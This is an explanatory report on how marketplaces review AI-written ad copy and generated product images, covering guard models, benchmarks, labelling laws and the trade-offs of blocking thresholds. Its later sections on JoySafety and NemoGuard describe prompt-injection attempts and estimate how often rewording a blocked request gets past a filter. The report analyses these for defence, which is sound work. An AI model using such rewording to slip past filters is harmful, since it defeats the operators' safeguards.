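*LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon system that writes and reviews search advertisements. The system looks up products that match a keyword and passes their titles and descriptions to Anthropic's Claude Haiku, which writes the copy. Supplying a model with retrieved documents is called retrieval-augmented generation.

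The method depends on retrieving the right products. An early version matched keywords to products with similar meanings, and confused the Stanley drinking cup with ice hockey's Stanley Cup. Human reviewers rejected 15% of its copy. A later version used the products that the shop's own search page displayed for each keyword, and reviewers rejected 2.79% of its copy in a larger test.

That test covered 150,000 pieces of copy generated for 10,000 real keywords. Almost half of the rejections were for irrelevance, and 13.9%, or about 580 pieces, were for exaggerated claims.

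The automated review first applies rules, such as rejecting copy that mentions sales or discounts. A language model then scores the remaining copy from 0 to 5 on its relevance to the keyword and on whether it is general enough to cover the range of products on offer. Its decisions matched those of the human reviewers 89.57% of the time. The table breaks this down as shares of all the copy.

| | System accepted | System rejected | Total |
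|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accepted | 88.31% | 8.90% | 97.21% |
| Reviewers rejected | 1.53% | 1.26% | 2.79% |

The reviewers rejected 2.79% of the copy, so a system that accepted everything would have agreed with them 97.21% of the time. If their rejections are counted as correct, the automated review had a recall of only 45% (1.26 ÷ 2.79) and a precision of 12%. It cost 1/200 as much as human review and took 1/42 of the time, so it could still be useful for choosing which copy people should read, although it would miss more than half of what they would have rejected.

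When the judging model was given only the keyword and the copy, it wrongly rejected 35.4% of all the copy. Adding product data cut this to 18.6%, and adding the score for generality cut it to 8.9%. The share it wrongly accepted stayed at about 1.5% in all three setups. Stricter thresholds lowered that share to 0.97% but raised wrongful rejections to 35.3%.

The human reviewers' decisions were not very reliable either. When the researchers rechecked a sample, they found mistakes in 3% of acceptances and 29% of rejections. If those rates hold for the whole set, the reviewers correctly rejected about 3,000 pieces of copy and wrongly accepted about 4,400. Some of the system's apparent errors may therefore have been correct decisions.

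These results may not apply to false claims, because neither score directly measures truth and few of the reviewers' rejections were for exaggeration.

### Starting from the rules instead of the claims

Copy can also break a rule by leaving something out, and a reviewer who checks only the claims on the page won't notice. *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (Purpura, Chen and Shinde, 2026) describes a method from the bank Capital One that starts with the rules. In one example, an advertisement for a temporary waiver of an account fee must give the date when the fee begins. A shop could have a similar rule for a tea subscription with a cheap first month.

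The system has two stages. The first converts the advertisement and each of 460 requirements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then selects the 50 requirements that match the advertisement most closely. The second gives a language model the advertisement and one of those requirements at a time. The model writes its reasoning, then a verdict on whether the advertisement breaks the requirement.

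A large Llama model created the violations by rewriting marketing copy to break a requirement while changing as little as possible, and confirmed that the new version broke it. The same process in reverse then produced a compliant version. Llama also labelled which requirements were relevant to each of 680 marketing emails. The scores therefore measure agreement with Llama's labels, which may differ from a compliance lawyer's judgement.

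The first stage found 89% of the relevant requirements. In the second, the best model, with three billion parameters, was 66.5% accurate on a test where guessing would give 50%. Its recall was 74% and its precision 64%, which implies it wrongly flagged about 41% of the compliant examples. If the two stages' errors are independent, the whole system would catch about 66% of violations (0.89 × 0.74).

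At that false positive rate, checking one compliant email against 50 requirements would produce about 20 false flags. The real number would probably be lower, because many of the requirements would have little to do with the email and be easier to dismiss. Reviewing the flags would still be a lot of work for the human supervisors whom Purpura and colleagues recommend.

Models of the same size that gave a verdict without reasoning scored at most 53%. Reasoning helped only after reinforcement learning, as with the YuFeng-XGuard guard model. The most successful training rewarded the model for using the right format and for explanations that resembled the reference ones, but not separately for a correct verdict. The researchers tested only models with one and three billion parameters, and expect larger ones to benefit more.

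### How well current models keep to the supplied facts

*EcomWriteBench* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a test from JD.com, evaluates much larger models. It contains 3,861 writing requests from 69 tasks, including product descriptions, recommendations and replies to customers. The researchers took the requests from real business processes, replaced private and company details, and translated the requests so that the set covers five languages.

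The test scores each response on whichever of 37 criteria apply to the task. The "Evidence Grounding" criterion requires the supplied input to support every claim and number, much like a comparison with the product record. Another criterion covers forbidden superlatives, invented discounts and unsupported numerical promises, which is closer to a policy check.

Three language models score the responses from 0 to 10, and the test averages their scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored highest on two groups of criteria, fidelity to the input (9.70) and safety and compliance (9.84). DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored lowest on both, with 7.42 and 9.31. The three judging models were also tested themselves, though averaging their scores should limit any favouritism.

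These averages don't show how often a model writes a false claim. A score of 9.70 could come from minor faults in many responses, or from 97 perfect responses and three complete failures. For a shop, three invented certificates in every hundred listings would be a serious problem.

To check the scoring method, Liang and colleagues asked people who work in retail to choose the better of two responses, and kept only the pairs on which everyone agreed. A single overall score from the judging models matched the workers' choice in 78.5% of pairs. Scoring each criterion separately raised this to 82.5%, and weighting the criteria based on the workers' choices raised it to 89.0%. This supports dividing a review into specific questions. However, the pairs were relatively clear-cut, and the workers were choosing the better text, not looking for unlawful claims.

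### Reviewing a reply while the shopper reads it

A shopping assistant usually streams its reply, meaning it displays the text as it generates it. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) explains that the operator can either hold back the whole reply until the review is complete, which keeps the shopper waiting, or show unchecked text.

Stream Qwen3Guard checks a reply as each token arrives, without waiting for the full text. Small classifiers added to the last layer of a Qwen3 language model label the reply so far as safe, controversial or unsafe. The guard flags the reply only after two consecutive tokens receive an unsafe or controversial label, so one stray label doesn't interrupt the conversation.

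Unfinished text is hard to judge. Suppose an assistant writes, "Some people drink chamomile for insomnia, but there is little evidence that it works." When the guard reaches "insomnia", the assistant has not yet written the caution.

Training such a guard requires examples that show where a reply becomes unsafe, and people often disagree about the exact token. The developers therefore produced the labels automatically. They cut each unsafe reply short after every token and had several models continue it. The unsafe part began at the first token that met two conditions:

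- At least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial.
- Another model judged the shortened reply to be unsafe as it stood.

According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the streaming version's F1 scores average about two points lower than those of Generative Qwen3Guard, which reads the complete text. On English replies, the eight-billion-parameter streaming version averaged 81.1% and the generative version 83.9%, using the better of strict and loose mode on each test.

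The developers also measured how quickly the guard flags unsafe text. In 813 unsafe replies, people marked the first sentence that was unsafe or controversial. The guard's first flag fell within that sentence almost 86% of the time. If the assistant displays each token immediately, the shopper will have read part of the sentence before the flag, and perhaps the forbidden claim itself.

In a separate test on the same replies, Kavumba and colleagues compared Stream Qwen3Guard in strict mode with their own StreamGuard, which predicts whether a reply is likely to become harmful. To train StreamGuard, they had four models write 16 continuations of each partial reply and averaged the harm scores.

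| Guard, 8 billion parameters | Flagged by the end of the marked sentence | Flagged later | Never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream Qwen3Guard, strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

Both guards wrongly flagged about 4.5% of safe replies that resemble unsafe ones, so StreamGuard's better results did not come from flagging more harmless text. These tests cover general harms such as violence and self-harm, so a guard might be slower to flag a health claim in ordinary advertising language.

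Checking whole sentences is a compromise. *SentGuard* (2026) checks each completed sentence while the assistant generates the next, and releases only text that has passed. The shopper waits slightly longer but sees nothing unchecked. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks every token before releasing it. For a shop, the advantage of checking sentences is that software can extract a complete claim and compare it with the product record.

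Alibaba Cloud sells a service that reviews streamed text, which arrives in fragments. According to its *Text moderation for streaming output from a language model*, the operator gives all fragments of a reply the same session number, and the service joins them before checking. It can then recognise "cures insomnia" even if the two words arrive separately. One version of the service can return a label for advertising compliance.

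The service can join only a limited amount of text. For the version that checks language models' replies, the documentation gives the limit as 5,000 characters in one place and 2,000 in another. An operator with long replies would need to find out which is right, because a claim near the end may depend on something near the beginning.

Checking more often reduces how much unreviewed text a shopper can see. Alibaba Cloud estimates that the language model itself would cost about 207,000 yuan a month for an application that generates ten replies a second, each about 1,000 tokens long.

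| Interval between checks | Payment plan | Monthly cost of review |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | Per check | 38,800 yuan |
| 200 tokens | Per check | 97,200 yuan |
| 5 to 10 tokens | Prepaid capacity | 16,700 yuan |
| 3 to 5 tokens | Prepaid capacity | 33,300 yuan |

At this volume, the prepaid plan makes checking every few tokens cheaper than checking every 500. If the system checked every 500 tokens, a shopper could read an entire short answer before the first check.

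A system can also go back and try again when it finds a problem. The Qwen3Guard developers tested this with a buffer of 40 tokens and up to five new attempts. On harmful prompts, the share of safe replies from a small Qwen model rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, as judged by a larger Qwen model. This added an average wait of 70 tokens.

### When the product record is wrong

Comparing copy with a product record shows only whether the two agree. If a merchant falsely enters "organic" in the record, the same claim in the description will pass. The studies of sales copy have the same limit. El and Zou treated the Amazon descriptions as true, and in the JD.com test a claim counts as grounded if the supplied input supports it.

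Suppose 100 listings falsely describe a product as organic, and for 80 of them the merchant has also entered "organic" in the product record. Even a perfect comparison of the copy with the record would catch only the other 20. A better language model wouldn't help with the 80, because neither the copy nor the record contains evidence that the claim is false.

Generated text can also end up in the product record. Amazon's tools suggest product attributes as well as descriptions, and sellers accept most of the suggestions with little or no editing. If a model labels a tea caffeine-free without evidence and the merchant accepts the label, a later review could treat it as evidence for the same claim in the description. To prevent this, the operator can store the source of each fact and decide which claims that source can support.

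| Source of the fact | Example | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| A document that staff have verified | A current organic certificate | The certified claim, until the certificate expires |
| The merchant's own entry | Twenty bags | Ordinary facts that a buyer can easily check |
| An AI suggestion that the merchant accepted | Caffeine-free | Nothing until the merchant supplies evidence |

Errors in the record also cause false alarms. A merchant might start selling the tea in boxes of 25 and describe the new box correctly, but forget to update the record. The review would find a contradiction but couldn't show which number was right. Automatically changing the copy to 20 would make a true description false, so the tool should ask the merchant.

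Even a genuine certificate may belong to a different product, or to an earlier batch from another supplier. The operator can compare its product name, holder and dates with the listing, and ask the issuing body whether it is valid. Somebody still has to inspect or test the tea bags to find out what is in them.

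## Reviewing generated product images and marking them as AI-made

A picture can mislead shoppers without words. If an image generator places chamomile tea on a pharmacy shelf, shoppers may take it for a medicine, and a filter that checks only text will miss the problem. Operators therefore review images too. A growing number of rules also require merchants or operators to tell shoppers that AI made a picture, which is a separate task from checking its accuracy.

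### What can be false in a product picture

Each kind of error in the table takes different information to detect. The examples are invented.

| What is wrong | Example | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Size or colour | A navy coat looks black, or a small kettle looks large | An unedited photograph and the product's measurements |
| Impossible effect | One wipe of a cloth removes a burn from a pan | Evidence of what the cloth can do |
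| False context | Boots that leak are standing in a stream | The product record, and a judgement about what the scene implies |
| Invented person | A smiling customer who doesn't exist is holding the tea | Information about how the merchant made the picture |
| Generator error | A model has three arms | Only the picture |

Software can compare a coat's colour in the generated picture with its colour in an ordinary photograph, if it allows for differences in lighting. Size is harder to check because a picture has no scale of its own. A reviewer has to estimate a kettle's height from a cup beside it, then compare the estimate with the height in the product record.

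A generated image may show a cleaning cloth accurately but give a false result, such as a burnt pan wiped clean. Comparing the image with photos of the cloth won't reveal this. Advertising law restricts claims in pictures as well as in text, so the reviewer needs the same evidence as for a written claim that the cloth removes burns.

An AI-generated person can look real, so the reviewer has to know how the merchant made the picture. The reviewer also has to know what role the person plays in it, because a generated model wearing a coat may do little harm, while a generated customer praising a tea amounts to a fake testimonial.

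### The AIGuard benchmark

The largest public test of this kind of review is *AIGUARD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Wuhan University and Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group. They collected 253,420 images from an e-commerce platform during 2024 and paired each with a written description. Most of the risky images came from the platform's advertising tools. Typically, a merchant uploads a photograph, a tool cuts out the product, and an image model generates a new background from the merchant's prompt. The product should stay the same, so most errors affect the scene, the scale or the people.

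| Category | Images | Risky images | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal body | 76,800 | 12,768 | A man with three arms |
| Violating physical laws | 90,880 | 15,154 | A smartphone floating in mid-air |
| Misleading or illogical context | 65,280 | 10,847 | A giant toothbrush in a forest |
| Harmful or problematic message | 20,460 | 5,116 | Words hidden in the background that offer fake certificates |

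The first three categories are mostly accidents. In the last, sellers of illegal goods or services deliberately blend words into a picture so that ordinary text-recognition software misses them.

To find risky images, the researchers sent experts every picture that users had complained about under a risk tag. Annotators labelled other images, and the researchers trained a small classifier on those labels to discard images that were almost certainly harmless. Three experts then gave each remaining image a category and a description in a fixed format, such as "The woman's left hand is deformed". They reviewed one another's labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. Any risky image the classifier discarded never reached the experts, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how often this happened.

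The team also built a detector with about 500 million parameters, based on BLIP, an existing model that links pictures with text. During training, the detector learned to judge whether an image was risky and to write the experts' description of it. Both tasks adjusted a set of 25 vectors, called soft prompts, which the model processes with the image in place of a written question. Training minimised the sum of two losses:

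Total loss = loss on the risk verdict + λ × loss on the description

Training gives the two losses equal weight (λ = 1). Learning to describe faults was meant to help the detector notice them. In use, the detector skips the description and returns only a risk score between 0 and 1, which saves time.

These are the F1 scores on the benchmark's test images:

| Model | Bodies | Physical laws | Context | Hidden messages | Overall |
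|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGuard detector | 86.3% | 87.3% | 83.6% | 46.3% | 79.1% |
| ViT-B/16, a small image classifier | 76.7% | 82.4% | 80.3% | 47.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, retrained on the dataset | 61.0% | 83.3% | 75.3% | 78.2% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, not retrained | 18.1% | 36.5% | 12.7% | 19.5% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, not retrained | 40.6% | 42.6% | 50.2% | 17.7% | 42.8% |

The detector's overall recall was 82.4%, compared with 72.9% for the retrained Qwen2-VL, Alibaba's image-and-text model. It also handled 56.7 requests a second on one graphics card, while Qwen2-VL handled 1.5. But it beat the small image classifier, which has 86 million parameters, by just 2.4 points of F1. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on the platform's own images rather than from the new method.

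Only 35% of the detector's flags for hidden messages were correct, compared with 86% for the retrained Qwen2-VL. The harmless images in this category also contain hidden words, such as "fashion shoes", so a model has to classify them by what the words mean, which a larger language model is better equipped to do. Training on descriptions lowered the small detector's F1 score in this category from 53.0% to 46.3%. A shop could use the detector for bodies and floating objects and a larger model for hidden text, though the larger model would then have to check every picture.

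The overall precision of 76% would probably fall in a working shop, where risky images are likely to be rarer than in the benchmark (about 17%). If the test images have the same mix as the benchmark, the detector wrongly flags about 5.4% of harmless ones. With the same error rates and only 1 risky image in 100, precision would be about 13%. Precision in practice might be higher than that, because the researchers had already removed many of the easiest harmless images.

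GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL are from 2024, and current models would probably do better even without retraining. Zhang and colleagues warn that risks on a live platform change quickly, so a detector fitted closely to this dataset may perform badly later.

A bigger limitation for shoppers is that the detector receives only the generated picture, without the merchant's photograph or the product record. If a navy coat comes out black, the error fits none of the four categories. The picture would look plausible, and nothing in it would lead the detector to flag it. Shoppers can often spot a third arm themselves, but they can't tell that the colour is wrong until the parcel arrives.

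### Taobao's action in March 2025

On March 27, 2025, Taobao announced a campaign against AI-generated pictures that deceive shoppers or harm original brands. According to the OECD's *Taobao Launches Crackdown on AI-Generated Fake Product Images*, an AI-written summary of press reports, the platform intercepted nearly 100,000 manipulated images. Taobao used real-time detection models, cleaned up existing data and tagged AI-made content.

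The figure was already in news headlines on the day of the announcement, so Taobao had presumably blocked most of those images before the campaign officially began. The headlines don't give the period it covers. The merchant who posted about generating 37,000 product images during a seven-day holiday made more than a third as many as Taobao blocked.

The figure also doesn't show how many deceptive images Taobao missed or how many honest ones it blocked by mistake, and it may include repeated uploads of the same picture. The word "fake" is ambiguous here because the campaign targeted both pictures that distorted products and pictures that infringed other brands' rights. An accurate picture of a dress could belong in the second group if the merchant had taken the picture from the dress's designer.

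### Risk labels and AI-content marks

Taobao's campaign involved two kinds of label that are easy to confuse. Operators use risk labels, which shoppers don't see, to decide which pictures to block, such as distorted ones. AI-content marks are for shoppers and mean only that AI made the content.

Alibaba Cloud sells the underlying checks as separate services, each charged per image. *Image Moderation 2.0* lists one for risks in AI-made images, one for detecting whether AI made an image, and one for finding hidden identifiers. A shop that bought only the detection service would learn that AI had generated the coat picture, but not that the coat was the wrong colour.

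Research on detecting AI-made images has progressed quickly. *SlopeGuard* (2026), a detector published in November, averaged 97.5% accuracy on a benchmark of 17 image generators and exceeded 90% on 16 of them. *VTONGuard* (2026) provides a more specialised test for pictures from virtual try-on systems, which generate an image of a person wearing a chosen garment.

Even a perfect detector of AI-made images would be a poor risk filter for a marketplace that offers merchants an image generator. It would flag every image made with the marketplace's own tool and let deceptive photographs through.

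### Visible notices, metadata and watermarks

A visible notice, such as the words "AI-generated", appears on or beside the picture. Shoppers can see it immediately, but someone can crop it out if it is part of the image.

Metadata is information stored in an image file alongside the picture, such as the date or the type of camera. Software can check it across millions of files. Shoppers normally see it only if the shop displays it in a notice.

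A mark stored in metadata is also easy to lose. A screenshot does not keep the original file's metadata. Many programs and websites discard metadata when they compress, resize or convert a picture, so a merchant who sends an image to a colleague through a messaging app may remove the mark without knowing it. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a picture is a real photograph.

A digital watermark changes the image itself, often too slightly for people to notice, so it may survive the loss of metadata, though heavy editing can damage it. Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for detecting and labeling AIGC* describes a process that combines watermarking with detection of AI-generated content and a final compliance check. Alibaba uses this process in Qwen and other products.

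### Amazon's tag and the New York law

In July 2026, Amazon told sellers to tag images and videos that contain photorealistic people generated by AI. Quartz (2026) linked the notice to a New York law that took effect in June.

Amazon sellers must add the keyword "contains-synthetic-performer" to a specified metadata field before uploading a file that shows a photorealistic AI-generated person, according to ChannelX's *Amazon AI Generated People image and video rules* (2026). The rule applies in all Amazon stores worldwide and covers product pictures, lifestyle pictures, videos and A+ content (Amazon's name for the enhanced material on product pages). It doesn't apply to images without people, such as a generated picture of a kettle on a kitchen table, to people who don't look photorealistic, or to real people whom the seller has altered with AI.

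Amazon says it will then show shoppers an indicator "where applicable". Сизов (2026) points out in *Amazon посилює боротьбу з використанням продавцями ШІ зображень* that the criteria it will use are unclear.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires a business that creates an advertisement for its goods or services to "conspicuously disclose" any synthetic performer that it knows the advertisement contains. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. A keyword inside an image file is hardly conspicuous, so a merchant who relies on it alone depends on Amazon to display the indicator.

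The law defines a synthetic performer as a digital creation meant to give the impression of a human performer, but not recognisable as any real one. An AI copy of a famous actor therefore falls outside the definition, although other laws protect people's likenesses. The law also exempts audio advertisements and those that use AI only to translate a performer's words. Advertisements for films, games and similar works are exempt if they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work does.

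The law doesn't hold newspapers, broadcasters and other media liable for the advertisements they carry. It doesn't name online marketplaces, but its list of exempt media is open-ended, so the merchant probably bears most of the risk. Advertising groups opposed the bill. Huamani (2026) reported in *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* that the American Association of Advertising Agencies argued the bill would create uncertainty and burden brands, while the actors' union SAG-AFTRA was its biggest supporter.

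### TikTok Shop and Etsy

TikTok Shop's rules require merchants to label content that AI has entirely or mainly generated or modified. They also prohibit using AI to change a product's size, colour or function, or to invent unrealistic effects, according to 陆. The ban on changing colour would cover the navy coat even if the merchant labelled the picture correctly.

The words "entirely or mainly" are open to interpretation. The manager of the Shanghai sunshade company told 陆 that he planned to avoid labels by having staff work on AI images. He considers content that people have reviewed and improved enough to be their own work. A reviewer who sees only the finished picture would find it hard to prove him wrong.

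On October 22, 2026, Etsy, a marketplace known for handmade goods, announced that most listings must include at least one unedited photograph of the actual item against a real background. Morton's *Etsy Bans AI-Generated Patterns, Tightens Listing Photo Rules* (2026) reports that even cropping, straightening and lighting changes count as edits. Sellers may still edit the other pictures, including with AI, as long as the results accurately represent the item. Radar Digital's *Etsy requires real photos and updates rules for AI in listings* (2026) reports exceptions for digital products, print-on-demand goods and customised items.

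Etsy also banned listings generated by bots without human involvement, and AI-written instructions such as crochet patterns and recipes. Listings for human-written patterns must show a real finished result. Buyers had complained about patterns that couldn't produce the toy in the picture, which they might discover only after hours of work.

The unedited photograph gives shoppers something to compare with the more attractive pictures. Automated review software could also check the coat's colour in every other image against the unedited photograph, a comparison the AIGuard detector can't make. But the merchant supplies this photograph too, so Etsy would still need a way to tell whether it shows the item for sale.

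Rijo (2026) reports in *Etsy forces sellers to show one unaltered photo in every listing* that Etsy didn't say in its announcement when the requirements would take effect. Morton notes that Etsy also hasn't explained how it will distinguish deliberate edits from automatic processing. Etsy plans to remove more listings as its detection tools improve. In *AI is just the newest threat to Etsy’s handmade promise*, Andrei Hagiu, who studies platforms at Boston University, tells Sataua (2026) that he expects imperfect enforcement because finding out how someone made an image is costly.

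### Labelling rules in China and the European Union

China's labelling rules are much broader than New York's. Since September 1, 2025, companies that provide generative AI have had to mark the metadata of the files it produces and put visible notices on content that could confuse the public. A national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the technical format.

Platforms that distribute the content must also tell users that it is AI-generated if the file's metadata contains the mark. If the mark is missing but the uploader declares that AI made the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only other signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated. These labels allow for lost metadata, but they cover only the picture's origin.

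Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of image generators to add machine-readable marks that make their output detectable as AI-made. Businesses that use AI to create a deepfake must disclose that it was made with AI. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes images of existing objects as well as people, if viewers would wrongly take the images for authentic, so a realistic generated picture of a real kettle could plausibly qualify.

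The Act set August 2, 2026, as the start date for Article 50. Later that month, the analyst Zhang Zhouping told 陆 that the article had taken effect. Generators already on the market may have longer to add machine-readable marks, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to give them until February 2027.

### Why an honestly marked image can still deceive

Suppose a merchant uses AI to show the navy coat as black and clearly labels the picture as AI-generated. The label is true, but a shopper could reasonably assume that AI made only the street in the background, and order the coat expecting it to be black.

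New York's rule doesn't address this problem. According to the law firm Croke Fairchild's *Client Alert* (2026), the duty to disclose depends on whether a synthetic performer is present, not on whether the advertisement is misleading. Amazon's tagging rule works similarly. A seller must tag a picture of a generated model wearing a coat of the right colour, but not a picture of a real model whose coat AI has recoloured. For the second picture, the operator has to rely on its other rules about accurate images.

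An operator can avoid confusing the two questions by recording their answers separately. These examples assume a rule that requires marks on all AI-made images.

| Picture | AI-content mark | Risk label |
|---|---|---|
| The real tea packet on a generated kitchen table | Yes | None |
| A navy coat that AI has turned black | Yes | Wrong colour |
| An ordinary photograph of the coat | No | None |
| An ordinary photograph of another company's product | No | Wrong item |

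The last row resembles a case that Sataua describes. A shopper paid $4.38 on Etsy for plans to build the picnic table in the listing's photograph. The plans were for a different table, and an industry group offered them free on its website. The photograph belonged to a furniture company that had never given the seller permission to use it. Nobody knows whether the listing involved AI. If the photograph was genuine, a detector of AI-made images would have been right to pass it.

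## Thresholds, false alarms and human review in large marketplaces

Whether a filter checks prompts, copy or pictures, the operator has to decide what score is high enough to block something. A threshold that is too low blocks content from honest merchants, while one that is too high lets through fake reviews and false health claims. Staff can judge the uncertain cases, but a large marketplace has far more content than they can review.

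### When to block, allow or refer

Suppose a request has a probability p of breaking the filter policy. Blocking it is a mistake only if it is permitted, and allowing it is a mistake only if it is forbidden. Let C_FP be the cost of wrongly blocking a permitted request (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of missing a forbidden one (a false negative). The expected costs are:

Block: (1 − p) × C_FP

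Allow: p × C_FN

Blocking is cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a wrong block costs $5 in lost sales and wasted time, and a miss costs $20 in complaints and refunds, the operator should block any request whose chance of being forbidden is above 5 ÷ (5 + 20), or 0.2. A request with a 30% chance should be blocked, even though it is probably fine. For invented reviews, a miss might cost $95, which lowers the threshold to 0.05. For mild exaggeration, a miss might cost only $5, which raises it to 0.5. An operator therefore needs different thresholds for different kinds of violation.

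The rule works only if p is a real probability, which a guard model's confidence score often isn't. The costs are also hard to estimate, and the merchant bears part of the cost of a wrong block. *DAIEM* (2025), a study of small sellers who trade informally online, quotes a seller whose post showed people in traditional, comfortable clothing. The platform flagged it for "nudity or sexually suggestive content". An operator that counts only its own losses will underestimate the harm of such mistakes and block too much.

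A third option is to refer the request to a person. If a review costs $1 and the reviewer is always right, the cheapest decisions in the first example are:

| Probability of a violation | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Allow | The expected cost of a miss is under $1 |
| 0.05 to 0.80 | Refer to a person | Either automatic decision would cost more than $1 on average |
| Above 0.80 | Block | The expected cost of a wrong block is under $1 |

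If a review cost more than $4, it would never be worthwhile. A shopping assistant must reply too quickly for a review anyway, so it would have to use the single threshold of 0.2.

Chinese platforms seem to follow similar reasoning when customers ask for refunds. Workers interviewed for *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) described systems that settle many claims automatically. Platforms accept some losses on small claims because investigating them would cost more, and one worker mentioned a limit of 20 yuan (about $3). A person reviews riskier claims, such as requests for a refund without a return, as well as claims from accounts with an unusual number of refunds.

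### Why most blocked requests can be legitimate

Suppose merchants and shoppers send 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.5% are forbidden. The input filter has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and the operator blocks every request the filter flags.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Permitted | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,700 | 985,300 | 1,000,000 |

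Of the 14,700 requests the filter blocks, 4,750 are actually forbidden. Its precision is therefore about 32%, and about two out of three blocked requests are legitimate. This happens even though the filter wrongly blocks only 1 in 100 permitted requests, because there are 199 permitted requests for every forbidden one.

Better recall would barely help. A filter that caught all 5,000 forbidden requests would still have a precision of only 33%. Reducing false positives makes much more difference, as these figures for the same requests and 95% recall show:

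| False positive rate | Wrongly blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,750 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,950 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 995 | 83% |

A filter with low precision can still save money. If a wrong block costs $5 and a miss costs $20, having no filter would cost $100,000, and automatic blocking would cost $54,750. If staff reviewed every flagged request at $1 each and made no mistakes, the total would fall to $19,700.

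But if a miss also cost only $5, having no filter would cost $25,000 and automatic blocking would cost $51,000. The operator would do better to switch the filter off, or at least to review requests before blocking them.

### JD.com's JoySafety

JoySafety is the open-source framework that JD.com uses to protect its generative AI services, including shopping assistants, customer service, medical consultations and tools for merchants. According to *About JD.com Open Source*, it handles hundreds of millions of calls a day and has an interception rate of over 95%.

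Suppose a shopper attempts prompt injection by typing a message meant to make an assistant ignore its instructions. In outline, the assistant's software would send the message to JoySafety, which checks for prompt injection, forbidden content and leaks of private data. If JoySafety detected the attack, it would intercept the call to the language model. Otherwise, the message would continue to the model.

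JD.com describes the 95% as a rate for attacks. A merchant's request for a tea description with an insomnia claim isn't an attack in that sense, so the figure may be a poor guide to ordinary advertising violations.

It is also unclear which test produced JoySafety's 95% figure. JD.com has a suitable kind of test set, JDSec, described in *SIA* (2026), a paper on the company's search model. JDSec covers eight types of risk, including prohibited items and commercial violations, and contains many prompts written to get around safeguards. But the paper doesn't connect JDSec with the 95% figure.

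Without a false positive rate, nobody can work out how many legitimate calls JoySafety stops. NVIDIA reports that NemoGuard JailbreakDetect, its detector of attacks on chatbots, missed 4.35% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.42% of harmless prompts on the JailbreakHub test set. Its recall of about 96% is close to JD.com's figure. Even at 100 million calls a day, fewer than JD.com reports, a false positive rate of 0.42% would stop roughly 420,000 legitimate calls daily. If each took a minute to review, JD.com would need about 875 reviewers working eight-hour days.

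The 95% figure also doesn't measure what happens when someone rewords a blocked request. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, a person who tried 14 of them would have about a 51% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, and people may learn from each refusal.

Comparing JoySafety with its rivals would require running them all on the same requests. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which tested several guard models in partnership with NVIDIA, notes that there is no common standard for evaluating such models.

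### Alibaba Cloud's AI Guardrails

Alibaba Cloud sells a similar service called AI Guardrails, with separate checks for prompts and generated content. The company's *Content moderation best practices for AI scenarios* recommends a check before generation and another after. When a merchant requests an image with a text prompt, the first check covers the text and the second covers the finished image. If the merchant uploads a photograph for the model to alter, both checks cover images.

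A call through Model Studio, the company's platform for running language models, works like this:

1. The shop's software sends the merchant's prompt with a setting that turns on the input check, the output check or both.
2. Model Studio selects the checking services for that language model. The versions that Alibaba Cloud recommends use Qwen3Guard.
3. The input service checks the prompt. If it passes, the language model writes a reply.
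4. The output service checks the reply. If it passes, the shop receives the text. If either check fails, the shop receives an error message instead.

In an example from Alibaba Cloud, a user asks for a plan to rob a bank and gets an error message about inappropriate output. The input check apparently let the request through, and the output check stopped the answer.

A shop can also call the checks directly and decide for itself what to do with the results. Alibaba Cloud's *API integration guide* explains that each response can include several risk labels, most with a confidence score from 0 to 100, and an overall risk level. The operator sets the scores that separate the levels. Alibaba Cloud recommends these actions:

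| Risk level | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| High | Block the content |
| Medium | Send it to a person |
| Low | Act on it only if high recall is essential |
| None | Allow it |

The operator can switch most labels on or off, but Alibaba Cloud keeps some permanently active. Changes take two to five minutes to apply. The labels listed for Model Studio cover subjects such as pornography, politics, gambling and superstition, but none of them covers an invented review or a claim that a tea treats insomnia.

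A shop can fill some of this gap with its own keywords, but Alibaba Cloud treats every match with a custom list as high risk by default. It would therefore recommend blocking even a harmless use of a word such as "insomnia". According to Alibaba Cloud's *Library management*, an operator can make lists more precise by exempting certain terms from checking or by requiring two words to appear together. A rule that requires both "tea" and "insomnia" would let through a novel about insomnia but still flag a truthful warning that a tea doesn't treat it.

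When the service blocks a shopping assistant's reply, it can substitute a prepared safe answer, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Features*.

A marketplace with an AI writing tool may need two Alibaba Cloud products. The *AI Guardrails product overview* recommends Guardrails for marketing copy generators and Content Moderation for product listings and fake reviews. The listing in the tea example falls into both categories. Alibaba Cloud advises customers in mixed cases to choose according to the main use, but a marketplace could instead use Guardrails when the tool writes the draft and Content Moderation when the merchant submits the listing. The second check would also cover copy from outside chatbots.

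### How much people can review

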